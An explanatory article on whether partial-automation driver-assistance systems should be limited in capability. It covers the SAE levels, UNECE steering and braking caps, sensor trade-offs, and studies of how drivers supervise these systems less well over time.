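# Should driver-assistance systems be limited in capability because a human driver covers their gaps?

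## What do driver-assistance systems leave to the driver?

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving while a person stays in charge of the car. Some only warn of a hazard or brake in an emergency. Others work continuously. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, and lane centring steers along the middle of a marked lane. A car that does both at once has partial automation, or Level 2. It can cover long stretches of motorway with little input from the driver, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in whenever the system errs or meets something it cannot handle, and remains responsible for the car. The vehicle rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) call such equipment driver control assistance systems, or DCAS. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs their approval for sale,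 is based on the same division of work between system and driver.

### One motorway trip

The driver accelerates down the slip road and merges unaided, then switches the assistance on. According to Kia's *Highway Driving Assist settings*, the system then helps to maintain the set speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and to keep the car centred in its lane. The driver now has little steering or pedal work to do, but she still has to watch the road as closely as before.

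Nissan warns in its 2025 owner's manual for the Leaf that Steering Assist only holds the car in the centre of the lane. It will not steer round an object or away from a vehicle that moves into the lane. If a ladder has fallen off a van and lies ahead, the driver must see it, choose a way past it and steer. By contrast, according to Hyundai's *HDA Basic Function Operation*, a Hyundai travelling above 40 mph shifts sideways within its lane when another vehicle runs close alongside, unless there is one on each side. A driver who changes from one make to another therefore has different duties, and has to learn them from the manual or from experience.

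Further on she catches up with a slow lorry. She decides whether and when to overtake, though some systems will help with the lane change once she signals. Then it starts to rain, and the lane markings become hard to see. According to Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*, Honda's steering assistance may suspend itself when it fails to detect the lane lines, and the owner can switch off the beep that accompanies this. If it does suspend itself, she has to steer again at once. Other errors come without warning. As the safety engineer Phil Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a Level 2 system need not warn anyone of a problem; the driver is supposed to notice it and prevent the crash. At her exit she goes back to driving entirely by hand.

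*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards, supplies the usual vocabulary for this division of work. It breaks driving in traffic into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, indicators and horn. A partial-automation system steers and controls speed. It also does some detecting and responding, because it has to detect a vehicle in order to follow it, but only as much as steering and speed control need. The driver's job is to "supervise", which in SAE's usage means monitoring the system, correcting it when it acts wrongly, and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone.

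### The levels, and the line between Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International sorts continuous automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | When the system cannot continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
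| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person takes over on request | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Any road and weather a typical driver could manage |

Responsibility for monitoring shifts from the driver to the system between Level 2 and Level 3. *Levels of Automation*, a public guide from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to SAE's terms, offers the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

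At Level 3, the driver may look away but may not fall asleep. SAE International requires her to be "receptive", in the way that a person can notice a fire alarm or telephone ringing without having listened for it. After asking her to take over, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. A Level 2 driver, by contrast, must be ready to perform the whole driving task immediately.

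The levels also differ in who must check the conditions in the last column. Every continuous system below Level 5 has system boundaries, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work. From Level 3 upwards, these are usually called the operational design domain. Nissan, for example, intends Steering Assist for well-developed motorways with gentle curves and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A Level 3 system must check that it is inside its domain and must not run outside it. SAE International does not require this of Level 2 systems, so the driver has to decide whether the system is appropriate for the road. Sometimes that is easy, as on a country lane with no central barrier. But Koopman points out that a driver can hardly know how worn lane paint can be before a camera stops detecting it, or how dense haze must be to count as the fog her manual warns about. He thinks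 every Level 2 system should enforce its own boundaries.

### A level is a role that the maker assigns

SAE International's levels express what the maker intends the system and the person each to do, so a Level 3 system is not necessarily more capable than a Level 2 system. The levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and no test or set of tests could settle a system's level conclusively. The elements in the table are minimum capabilities, so a Level 2 system may do much more than steer and keep its distance. It may turn at junctions and stop for red lights, a range that people in the industry informally call "Level 2+". It stays at Level 2 as long as the maker says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

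Two cars with the same behaviour can therefore sit at different levels. A company developing a driverless taxi may test prototypes with an employee at the wheel who watches and intervenes. Under SAE's rules, each prototype is a Level 4 vehicle under test because the company is building a Level 4 vehicle. If the company sold the same car to the public with an instruction to supervise it at all times, it would be Level 2. Koopman says the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". Regulators have largely accepted this. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that US federal policy in 2016 let manufacturers determine the level of their own systems, with NHTSA reviewing the choice and advising them where it disagreed.

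"Level 2" describes the driver's duties. It does not specify how often she will have to intervene, which might be every few minutes in one car and once in several months in another. SAE International also says that a level carries no judgement about performance or safety. How capable a Level 2 system should be is therefore a design question that the label does not settle.

The levels also leave out many safety features. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, act briefly in a dangerous situation and then stop. SAE International does not count them as driving automation, since the driver's role is the same before, during and after the intervention. Cars with partial automation usually have these features too, and a driver who feels the car brake may not know which function did it. The distinction matters for any proposal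 to limit assistance, because someone can argue that continuous steering should do less, so that the driver stays involved, and still want emergency braking to be as capable as possible.

### Three things that "limited" can mean

The fallen ladder is an example of a gap, a situation on the road that the system cannot handle and leaves to the driver. It lies within the system boundaries, on the kind of motorway for which Nissan designed Steering Assist, so a driver who follows the manual will still meet it. Gaps exist because of cost and technical difficulty, and the driver's presence makes them acceptable in a product on sale. UNECE applies this reasoning to traffic law. A system may be unable to comply with every rule in every country, but the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

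Lane changes are an example of a withheld function, one that the system could perform but is not allowed to. When the driver signals, Hyundai's motorway system helps the car into the next lane on that side if the software determines that the change is possible. Hyundai's *Highway Driving Assist operation*, from the British manual, adds that the driver must first press a button to enable the function. The driver still decides whether to change lanes, although the car evidently has much of the machinery to do so unprompted. Hyundai does not claim that the car could do this safely.

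An output limit caps how hard the system may steer, brake or accelerate. If lane centring could turn the wheel only gently, nobody would notice the cap on a long motorway bend, but on a tight curve the car would drift towards the outside of the lane unless the driver steered too. Honda lists sharp curves among the conditions in which its system may suspend itself. A cap of this kind could explain that, but Honda gives no reason, and the same thing would happen if the camera could not detect the lane line round the bend. The argument for such caps is that a weak error is easier to correct than a strong one. Koopman classes sudden swerves, and braking too quick for an ordinary driver to counter, as design defects for which nobody should blame the person supervising.

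These limits can feel identical to the driver, because in each case she does something the car does not, but makers have opposite reasons for them. A maker leaves a gap in the system because the driver is there to cover it, whereas a withheld function or an output limit holds back something the system could do, so that the driver stays involved or can still correct it. An argument for one is therefore not automatically an argument for the other. A person might think it reckless to sell a car that cannot detect a stationary lorry, but sensible to sell one that waits for a signal before it changes lane.

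### The dilemma

A driver-assistance system is allowed to have gaps because the driver covers them, but the fewer gaps it has, the less reason the driver has to pay attention. UNECE makes both points in consecutive paragraphs of the regulation. The first states that the driver's involvement makes up for what the system cannot do. The second states that a better system makes the driver more likely to trust it and to supervise it less over time, and even to mistake it for full automation. In the University of York's *Driver assist*, Richard Hawkins traces the problem to the safety case, the documented argument that a product is safe enough to use. For many assistance systems, that argument assumes a driver who knows what is going on and can take back control, and Hawkins doubts that either is reliably true of ordinary motorists. Leaving the gaps open means relying on the driver every time,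 but removing them one by one does not obviously help, because each removal also takes away an occasion on which the driver had to act.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that the problem originates in the levels of automation themselves. They criticize what automation researchers call leftover allocation, in which engineers automate as many tasks as the technology permits and assume that a human will do the rest, without choosing those remaining tasks to suit a person. At Level 2, the driver's job is largely to monitor the system and, at unpredictable moments, to take over everything at once. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up such monitoring for long. The driver must also decide when to switch the system off, although much of the information needed for that decision is hidden inside the software. Canellas and Haga compare the driver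 to a member of a two-person team in which only the other member has seen the instructions. She knows that her partner may stop without notice, that she will then have to finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be her fault.

Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla responded that Huang knew its Autopilot system was imperfect and that the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga, writing after his death, argue that such inattention is a foreseeable result of the design, and that a maker that can foresee it shares the responsibility.

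Canellas and Haga make a strong case against the job that Level 2 gives the driver and a weaker one against the levels themselves. SAE International says that it imposes no requirements on anyone, and that a "role" is what is expected of a person, whatever that person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. These definitions are coherent, but they cause harm when a maker or regulator uses them as a design, because the entry "driver" in the table then makes a problem look solved when the design only assumes that the driver will do the task. Canellas and Haga cite Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, as denying that he ever meant it as a prescription for designers. Their evidence comes mostly from aviation and laboratory research, with one survey of 1,212 car owners, so it gives good reason to expect trouble on the road but doesn't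 measure how much there is.

The criticism implies that someone should check whether the leftover tasks make sense to the driver, but it doesn't settle whether a system should do more or less. Koopman applies this check to traffic lights. If a car never responds to them, the driver soon learns that she must respond to every one. A car that stops for most lights but not all is arguably more dangerous, because she can't tell which ones she must handle. In his view, a warning in the manual that the system "might not detect all traffic lights" does little to help, because it doesn't explain what she should look for.

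## How are these systems deliberately held back, and for what technical reasons?

Output limits exist mainly to keep a system's errors correctable, a property engineers call controllability. UNECE defines it as a measure of the probability of avoiding harm once the driver, the system or something outside the car has created a hazardous condition. It is a probability because drivers differ, and a swerve that most would correct may still cause someone to crash.

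The idea of capping a system's output comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with failures in electronics. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avert the harm. NHTSA followed the early steps of this procedure when it studied a generic lane-centring system. If the harm is easy to avert, the standard's requirements are less strict for the hardware and software that might fail. A maker can therefore either build steering electronics that almost never fail dangerously or cap their output so that a failure is gentle.

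UNECE requires that the driver be able to control the effects of everything the system does, including when it fails, reaches its boundaries or switches off, with allowance for the driver's reaction time. It suggests limiting the steering output, adjusting the car's position in the lane, identifying the type of road, judging what other road users are doing, and monitoring the driver. The manufacturer chooses which of these to combine and must explain the choice to the authority that approves the car. Later amendments, outlined in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), add controllability requirements for complex situations.

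### The steering limits

The original 2024 text of Regulation 171 sets numerical limits for only a few of these things. While keeping a vehicle in its lane, the system may normally produce a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s² in cars, a little under a third of the acceleration of gravity, and 2.5 m/s² in buses and lorries. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration builds up, may not exceed 5 m/s³ when averaged over half a second. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. *Intelligent transport systems*, a standard for lane-keeping assistance from the International Organization for Standardization, has the same values for acceleration and jerk.

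Even in normal driving, a car accelerates sideways in every bend, at a rate equal to the square of its speed divided by the bend's radius. The cap on sideways acceleration therefore also limits how fast the system can take a curve. At 3 m/s², a bend of 250 m radius allows about 99 km/h, and UNECE expects the system to be able to slow down for a tighter one.

Slowing down has drawbacks when the rest of the traffic does not, so UNECE allows a car to exceed 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration on four conditions. The display must show the driver the situation that may require it, no inattention warning may be active, the system must remain predictable and controllable, and the car must not exceed the speed limit that the system has determined. Most of these conditions help keep the strong steering from surprising the driver. A driver who is watching the road and knows about the bend from the display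 can better judge whether the car is taking it correctly.

### A steering fault, worked through

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, with 0.85 m to spare on each side. The system mistakes a seam of tar for the lane line and steers towards the next lane at the full 3 m/s². Distance under constant acceleration is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so the car reaches the line after √(2 × 0.85 ÷ 3), or about 0.75 seconds. If jerk is limited to 5 m/s³, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to build up and the car reaches the line after about 1.0 seconds.

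UNECE's jerk limit is looser than that because it applies to an average. Acceleration may jump by 2.5 m/s² at once if it then stays constant for half a second, and in this worst case the car reaches the line in about 0.8 seconds. In *Safety*, comma.ai gives a similar figure for openpilot, its driver-assistance software. Under the ISO limits, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways. comma.ai also forbids anyone who publishes a modified version from disabling the checks on excessive steering and braking, which is sensible because a cap can't protect against a fault that also removes the cap.

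The driver has less time than these figures suggest. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² for 0.75 seconds reaches the lane line moving sideways at 2.3 m/s, so it will continue into the next lane. To keep it in its lane, the driver would have to start steering back equally hard within about 0.5 seconds, or 0.8 seconds if jerk is capped throughout.

A supervising driver may not respond to a fault in time. According to Koopman, the time between a visible problem and the start of a response is a fraction of a second at best. It can run to tens of seconds when the situation needs thought, and it is longer when the driver doesn't expect to act. UNECE sets no reaction time for the supervising driver, but its lane-change calculation allows a driver approaching from behind about 1.4 seconds between the first visible sideways movement and having to brake. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement.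 If the supervising driver took the same time to respond, she would be too late, because the faulty car would have moved at least 1.8 m sideways, and only 1.7 m separates it from a similar car travelling alongside in the middle of its own lane.

The comparison somewhat underestimates a driver who has her hands on the wheel. She can feel it turn before the car has moved noticeably, and the 50-newton limit matters here because her grip already resists the turn. Even so, the cap cannot ensure that an attentive driver keeps the car in its lane. It makes a serious outcome less likely, mainly where the neighbouring lane is empty.

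A stricter cap would give the driver more time but would greatly limit what the system can do. The time the car takes to reach the line is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration, so doubling that time means cutting the cap to a quarter of its value.

| Cap on sideways acceleration | Time to the lane line, without a jerk limit | Highest speed on a bend of 250 m radius |
|---|---|---|
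| 4 m/s² | 0.65 s | 114 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 0.75 s | 99 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.1 s | 70 km/h |
| 0.75 m/s² | 1.5 s | 49 km/h |

A system with the lowest of these caps would either stop steering in bends that drivers take routinely or have to take them very slowly. Cutting out is also dangerous. If steering support suddenly stops in a bend taken at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², the car runs straight on and crosses the outer line in 0.75 seconds, as in the tar-seam example. UNECE therefore requires the system to avoid a sudden loss of steering support when it reaches its limits.

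Some in the industry have wanted the cap higher. UNECE's *UN R79* (2019) records a proposal to raise it to 4 m/s² in an older steering regulation, at speeds up to 80 km/h, provided that there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4 °C. Those conditions addressed tyre grip but did not help the driver, who would have had a tenth of a second less to react. The proposal was superseded, but Bocharov and Van Impe (2024), in *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)*, still list "more dynamic control" among the industry's main requests. They were chair and secretary of the group that drafted Regulation 171, and they present its mix of audits, track tests and road tests as a way to avoid specific limit values. The finished regulation is a compromise that sets a numerical limit but provides a way to exceed it.

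The steering cap limits how fast a fault can move the car sideways, so that the driver has time to correct it. Better cameras would make faults rarer, but the cap would still be needed because they would neither slow the sideways movement when a fault occurs nor make the driver react faster. A second, independent way of catching errors before the driver has to would remove the reason for the cap, and a car with that would be well on its way to not needing the driver.

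The cap is a disadvantage when the right response is a hard swerve. At 3 m/s², the car in the example needs at least 1.5 seconds to move sideways by its own width and straighten up again, and at 108 km/h it travels 46 m in that time. At 6 m/s² it would need 33 m. If an obstacle comes into view between 33 m and 46 m ahead, steering within the cap fails where stronger steering could work, and the driver has to provide that stronger steering. Emergency steering functions can provide some of it, though UNECE allows lane centring to suppress them in some circumstances, which it does not allow for automatic emergency braking.

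### How hard cruise control may brake

Under Regulation 171, UNECE requires only that braking remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, with an exception where safety requires harder braking. The regulation sets no general numerical limit. The numerical limits come from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the standard's braking limit as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² at high speed. Jerk is also capped, at 5 m/s³ below 18 km/h and 2.5 m/s³ above 72 km/h, according to Nalic, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*.

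These limits exist partly for comfort and partly because the system may brake without reason. The driver can override it with the accelerator, but if she takes 1.5 seconds to do so, braking at 3.5 m/s² will already have slowed the car by 19 km/h. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² would have slowed it by 43 km/h. The person most at risk is the driver behind, who can't override the braking and may be following too closely. The limit is therefore stricter at high speed, where strong braking would otherwise be most useful.

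Limited braking becomes a problem when the car in front brakes hard. If two cars are travelling at 90 km/h and the leader brakes at 5 m/s² while the follower, under cruise control, brakes at 3.5 m/s², the follower needs 27 m more to stop, even if both start braking at the same instant. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the current edition of the cruise-control standard, permits a following gap as short as 0.8 seconds. That is 20 m at this speed, so the cars collide unless something else intervenes. If the follower's braking also builds up at only 2.5 m/s³, the extra distance grows to about 44 m. Covering that distance takes a gap of more than 1.7 seconds, which is longer than the 1.5 seconds many drivers would consider cautious.

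Cars in real traffic do brake like this. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) describes a stop in which both the leading and the following car went from about 55 mph to standstill in ten seconds, braking at up to around 5 m/s². That peak was almost double the limit observed in the cruise-control data, so the makers evidently set it well within what ISO allows. In another case the system failed to brake in time, and the driver had to take over at 36 km/h, when the gap was already unsafe. These incidents make the arithmetic above plausible, but they do not establish how often the cap causes trouble.

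Automatic emergency braking covers part of the shortfall. UNECE requires it on any car with partial automation and forbids the assistance system from switching it off. But it acts only when a collision is close, and may soften the impact rather than prevent it.

Unlike the steering cap, the braking cap would lose most of its justification if perception improved, because there is little reason to limit braking force in a system that almost never brakes by mistake. Passengers would still want ordinary stops to be gentle, but their comfort is no reason to prevent a hard stop when the car ahead brakes hard.

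### False braking and missed braking

Engineers have to choose how much evidence a system needs before it brakes by itself. If it acts on weak evidence, it will sometimes brake for a shadow or a road sign, but if it waits for strong evidence, it will sometimes fail to brake for a car. With a given set of sensors, engineers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Stationary hazards are hard to identify, particularly with radar. Radar measures approach speed well, which makes a moving car easy to pick out. But a broken-down car, a bridge, a sign gantry and a drain cover all approach at the speed the radar-equipped car is travelling. Older automotive radars also measured height and direction poorly at long range, so they could not reliably distinguish an object in the lane from one above or beside it. Suppose a car passes 20,000 harmless objects for every stopped vehicle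 in its lane. If its software mistakes one in a thousand of those objects for a vehicle, it will brake falsely twenty times for every time it brakes correctly.

Designers of some cruise-control systems therefore made the software ignore stationary objects when the car was moving fast. The ISO standard allows this, since it does not require systems to respond to stationary or slow-moving objects. It defines slow-moving as less than 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is greater. For a car travelling at 108 km/h, that includes the back of a queue moving at 10 km/h. The maker must tell the driver if the system does not respond to stationary objects, but a sentence in the owner's manual is enough.

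One exception can mislead the driver. A full-speed-range system, which can brake to a standstill, will attempt to stop behind a vehicle it was already following, because the software has detected it moving, which is good evidence that it is a vehicle. After her car has stopped behind others in a dozen traffic jams, the driver may conclude that it stops for stationary cars. But if the van she is following changes lanes to avoid a broken-down car, her own car can speed up towards the stationary one.

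The limit on braking makes the problem harder. At 3.5 m/s², a car needs about 129 m to stop from 108 km/h, and more if the braking builds up slowly, compared with 28 m from 50 km/h. At the higher speed, the system must therefore identify an object from more than four times as far away, where its sensors are least able to distinguish objects. If it could brake at 8 m/s² from 108 km/h, it could wait until the object was 56 m away.

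The driver's presence also influences where designers set the threshold for braking. The driver is supposed to deal with an obstacle the car misses, but a false stop on a motorway is plainly the car's fault, and the driver may not be able to override it in time. A maker who reasons this way will tolerate more misses than one who has no driver to rely on. When such a car fails to brake for a broken-down vehicle, the radar may well have detected it and the software discarded the echo.

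Many newer cars combine radar with cameras, which can recognise a stopped vehicle by its shape, and these cars will brake for one in at least some conditions. UNECE expects a system that detects a risk of collision to try to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, but that doesn't mean every system will detect the risk. ISO's draft revision of the cruise-control standard keeps the exemption for stationary and slow objects, so a driver can't tell from the age of her car whether it will brake for a stopped vehicle.

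Better sensors remove the reason for disregarding stationary objects, and to a good extent they already have. They reduce both false stops and missed ones, so engineers no longer have to accept more missed stops in exchange for fewer false ones, or at least not as many as before. Until sensors fully remove the need for this trade-off, its worst result is that cars hit stationary objects at close to full speed.

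### Restriction to certain roads and speeds

A maker can also keep the system out of situations where a driver would struggle to correct its mistakes. A motorway with a central barrier has no oncoming traffic, nobody should be crossing on foot, and bends are gentle, so the driver has more room to correct most faults than on a city street. A May 2026 UNECE proposal defines a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical separation between the two directions, and no pedestrian crossings, railway crossings or at-grade junctions. The proposed changes also cover driving with hands off the wheel.

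A system can be confined to such roads only if the car can identify the road it is on. A camera can read signs and lane lines, but it can't see round a bend or over a crest. A stored map can supply the type of road, the curvature ahead and the position of the next exit, and some makers let their systems run only on roads that they have mapped in advance. The map data gives the car time to slow down for a bend, or to alert the driver well before its support ends. However, maps can become outdated. If roadworks have shifted the lanes overnight, a system that relies on its map may follow the old layout without detecting the error.

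UNECE requires the system to aim to detect its own boundaries, though not necessarily with a map. When the system detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. If it cannot detect a particular boundary, the manufacturer must justify to the approval authority why this is safe.

Limits on speed follow from similar reasoning, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 3.5 m/s², a car needs 40 m to stop from 60 km/h and 186 m from 130 km/h, and its sensors have to be reliable over that whole distance. This matters most where no driver is watching. UNECE first allowed Level 3 automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h, on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and called this a first step. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to look further ahead than the car can, so UNECE allows assistance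 to continue up to the country's highest speed limit.

Some systems have a minimum operating speed instead. ISO's lane-keeping standard sets a basic range of 72 to 108 km/h, though it allows a wider one, and simpler cruise control may stop working below a minimum speed. The driver then has to take over at an awkward moment, as traffic bunches up and slows.

Technology is gradually removing these restrictions. Longer-range sensors justify higher speeds, and a car that recognises junctions and road types for itself depends less on a map. But better sensors do not give the driver more time to act when a child steps off the kerb and the car does not react, so the case for keeping partial automation off busy streets remains even after considerable progress. The drawback of such road restrictions is that the system gives no steering support on undivided country roads, where drifting across the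 centre line can cause a head-on collision. UNECE requires these cars to have either a lane-departure warning or brief corrective steering, which may still help there. People disagree about whether makers should have to confine their systems to suitable roads.

Limiting the speed at which a system may assist the driver reduces safety little in itself, but enforcing the limit takes some care. If the driver accelerates past the permitted speed, the system is no longer allowed to assist her. If her hands are off the wheel at that moment, switching off the steering support at once would leave nobody steering. UNECE gives this as a case in which the manufacturer should keep the steering support on.

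## Do drivers supervise less well when the system is better?

The limits on steering and braking give a driver time to act, but she can use it only if she is watching and realises that she has to. Most researchers who study this compare people driving with assistance on and with it off, and they find fairly consistently that drivers watch the road less with it on. A comparison between a system that often needs correcting and one that rarely does is more useful for deciding how capable a system should be, but few driving studies make it directly.

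### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that people supervise a system less well when it is better predates driver assistance. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps the process steady and an operator watches for trouble. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

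Bainbridge thought people would supervise automation badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop checking a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. Their manual skills fade, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, whereas a driver whose car is heading for a barrier has a second or two. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

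Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and motorway driving differs from control-room work. The moving scene ahead may hold a driver's attention better than a steady dial would, and most drivers still get some practice at driving by hand. Even so, Strauch's later assessment, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, credits her with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents.

Bainbridge rejected adding failures on purpose to make them less rare, because the operator would stop trusting the system. She cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Her argument does leave room for withholding some functions, since a task always left to the driver is not a failure and gives the driver no reason to distrust the rest of the system.

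Liu and Hiraoka (2018) apply similar reasoning to cars in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*. They define over-trust as trusting the system when it cannot handle the task. By this definition, a driver may feel the same on a clear road as when approaching a broken-down lorry that the system cannot handle, yet be over-trusting only near the lorry, which makes over-trust hard for her to notice in herself. They expect the problem to become more common as systems improve, but they offer only a model and no data.

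### What changes when the assistance is on

The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) is a British government review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Thirty used real cars, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys. Overall, drivers paid less attention and were less aware of what was happening around them with the system on than when driving manually.

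Some of the clearest examples come from simulators. Eddine and colleagues (2024) found that drivers using assistance spent more time looking at billboards and recognised more of them afterwards. In a test similar to the old vigilance experiments, Greenlee and colleagues (2022) had drivers distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely from those that had stopped dangerously. With assistance on, drivers got worse at this as the drive went on, and towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that were not there. In manual driving, these false alarms became rarer over time.

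Drivers also act later with assistance. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with assistance than without it, and came closer to a collision. Most drivers responded to hazards proactively when driving manually.

Other measurements show little or no decline. Shutko and colleagues (2018) observed Tesla owners in everyday driving and found that they kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. People look away in manual driving too, so that figure alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from several on-road studies, some of which recorded brain activity, that found drivers about as engaged with assistance as without it. But the Department for Transport points out that all the participants in these studies were new to the system. New users have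 good reason to watch closely and haven't had time to learn that the system rarely fails.

The effect also depends on the driver's state. Ahlström and colleagues (2021) found that assistance made drivers on a Swedish motorway sleepier mainly at night, with little or no effect by day, so it seems to have made already tired drivers more tired.

### What happens with experience

In everyday driving, people appear to become less attentive as the novelty of the system wears off. Dunn and colleagues (2021), whose work the Department for Transport summarises, observed drivers over 20 months. Those with experience of partial automation were nearly twice as likely to do something else at the wheel with the system on as when driving manually. Drivers less familiar with the system tended to do this less.

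Part of that difference may arise because people switch the system on where they would have picked up the phone anyway, such as on quiet stretches of motorway. But Stapel and colleagues (2022) found that drivers made phone calls as often with assistance as without it, and were slightly less inclined to text.

Reagan and colleagues (2021) compared manual driving, adaptive cruise control alone, and Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) report in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* that drivers were more likely to handle their phones with Pilot Assist than in either of the other two conditions. The longer they drove with it, the more of them took their hands off the wheel, although it is a hands-on system. This is evidence that handing over more of the task reduces engagement further. Carsten and colleagues also cite research suggesting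 that this happens because drivers tend to look only at what matters for the part of the driving they still control. The comparison doesn't show, though, whether drivers also disengage when a system does the same task more reliably.

Experience sometimes teaches people what the system cannot do, which could make them better supervisors. Walker and colleagues (2018) found that after a real drive, people trusted the car less in situations such as rain or a deer crossing the road, including situations they had not encountered. More often, the studies in the British review found that trust rose with use, but knowledge did not reliably rise with it. In two of the studies, owners of cars with partial automation understood the systems no better than people who had never owned one. One of these, a survey of more than 700 Tesla owners and non-owners by Zhang and colleagues (2024), found that only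 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night.

Complacency doesn't always take time to develop. One user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* recalled not paying attention when the car was new, until the system cut out.

A 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared users of three products. General Motors' Super Cruise lets the driver take her hands off the wheel, Tesla's Autopilot requires her to hold it, and Nissan's ProPilot Assist steers together with her. According to Carsten and colleagues, 38% of ProPilot Assist users had never received an inattention warning, compared with 16% of Autopilot users and 10% of Super Cruise users. The car had locked out 44% of Super Cruise users and 38% of Autopilot users at least once for ignoring warnings.

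These numbers depend on the warning systems as much as on the drivers, so they are not a reliable ranking of attentiveness. A car with a strict camera will issue more warnings than a car with a lenient sensor, even if the same person drives both. A more informative finding is that Super Cruise users were the most likely to regard their car as fully self-driving. Carsten and colleagues attribute this to the weaker physical link between driver and controls, though they concede that the three groups of users may have differed in age or temperament.

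### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

Most of these studies measure where drivers look or what they do with their hands. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed that a driver can do both correctly and still fail. The paper reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, and its main result comes from 76 of them.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses those 76 drives and describes the set-up. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. It followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The researchers had told participants to supervise throughout and that they would have to deal with some things themselves, such as objects in the lane. Anyone who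 looked away too long or too often received a reminder.

After 30 minutes the road passed over a crest, and a stationary object came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The object was a rubbish bag for some drivers and an inflatable car for others. The vehicle in front then hid it again before swerving out of the lane when the participant's car was about 60 m, or three seconds, from the object. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning. A hard stop from 70 km/h takes about 24 m, so a driver who braked within roughly 1.9 seconds of the swerve could have stopped in time.

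Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. The reminders kept people looking ahead and holding the wheel, but requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to the crash rate. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the drivers who crashed reacted later at every step, from first showing surprise to steering and braking, and that some never touched the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

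This is the same hazard as when a van changes lane to avoid a broken-down car, except that this driver saw the obstacle and waited for the software to react.

With 76 people, the true share could plausibly lie between about 19% and 39%. The setting may also have inflated the observed share, because two members of staff were sitting in the back and participants on a closed track may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything solid. Pipkorn and colleagues report that only drivers with high trust crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the event, and someone who has just run into a rubbish bag has a motive to say that she was relying on the car.

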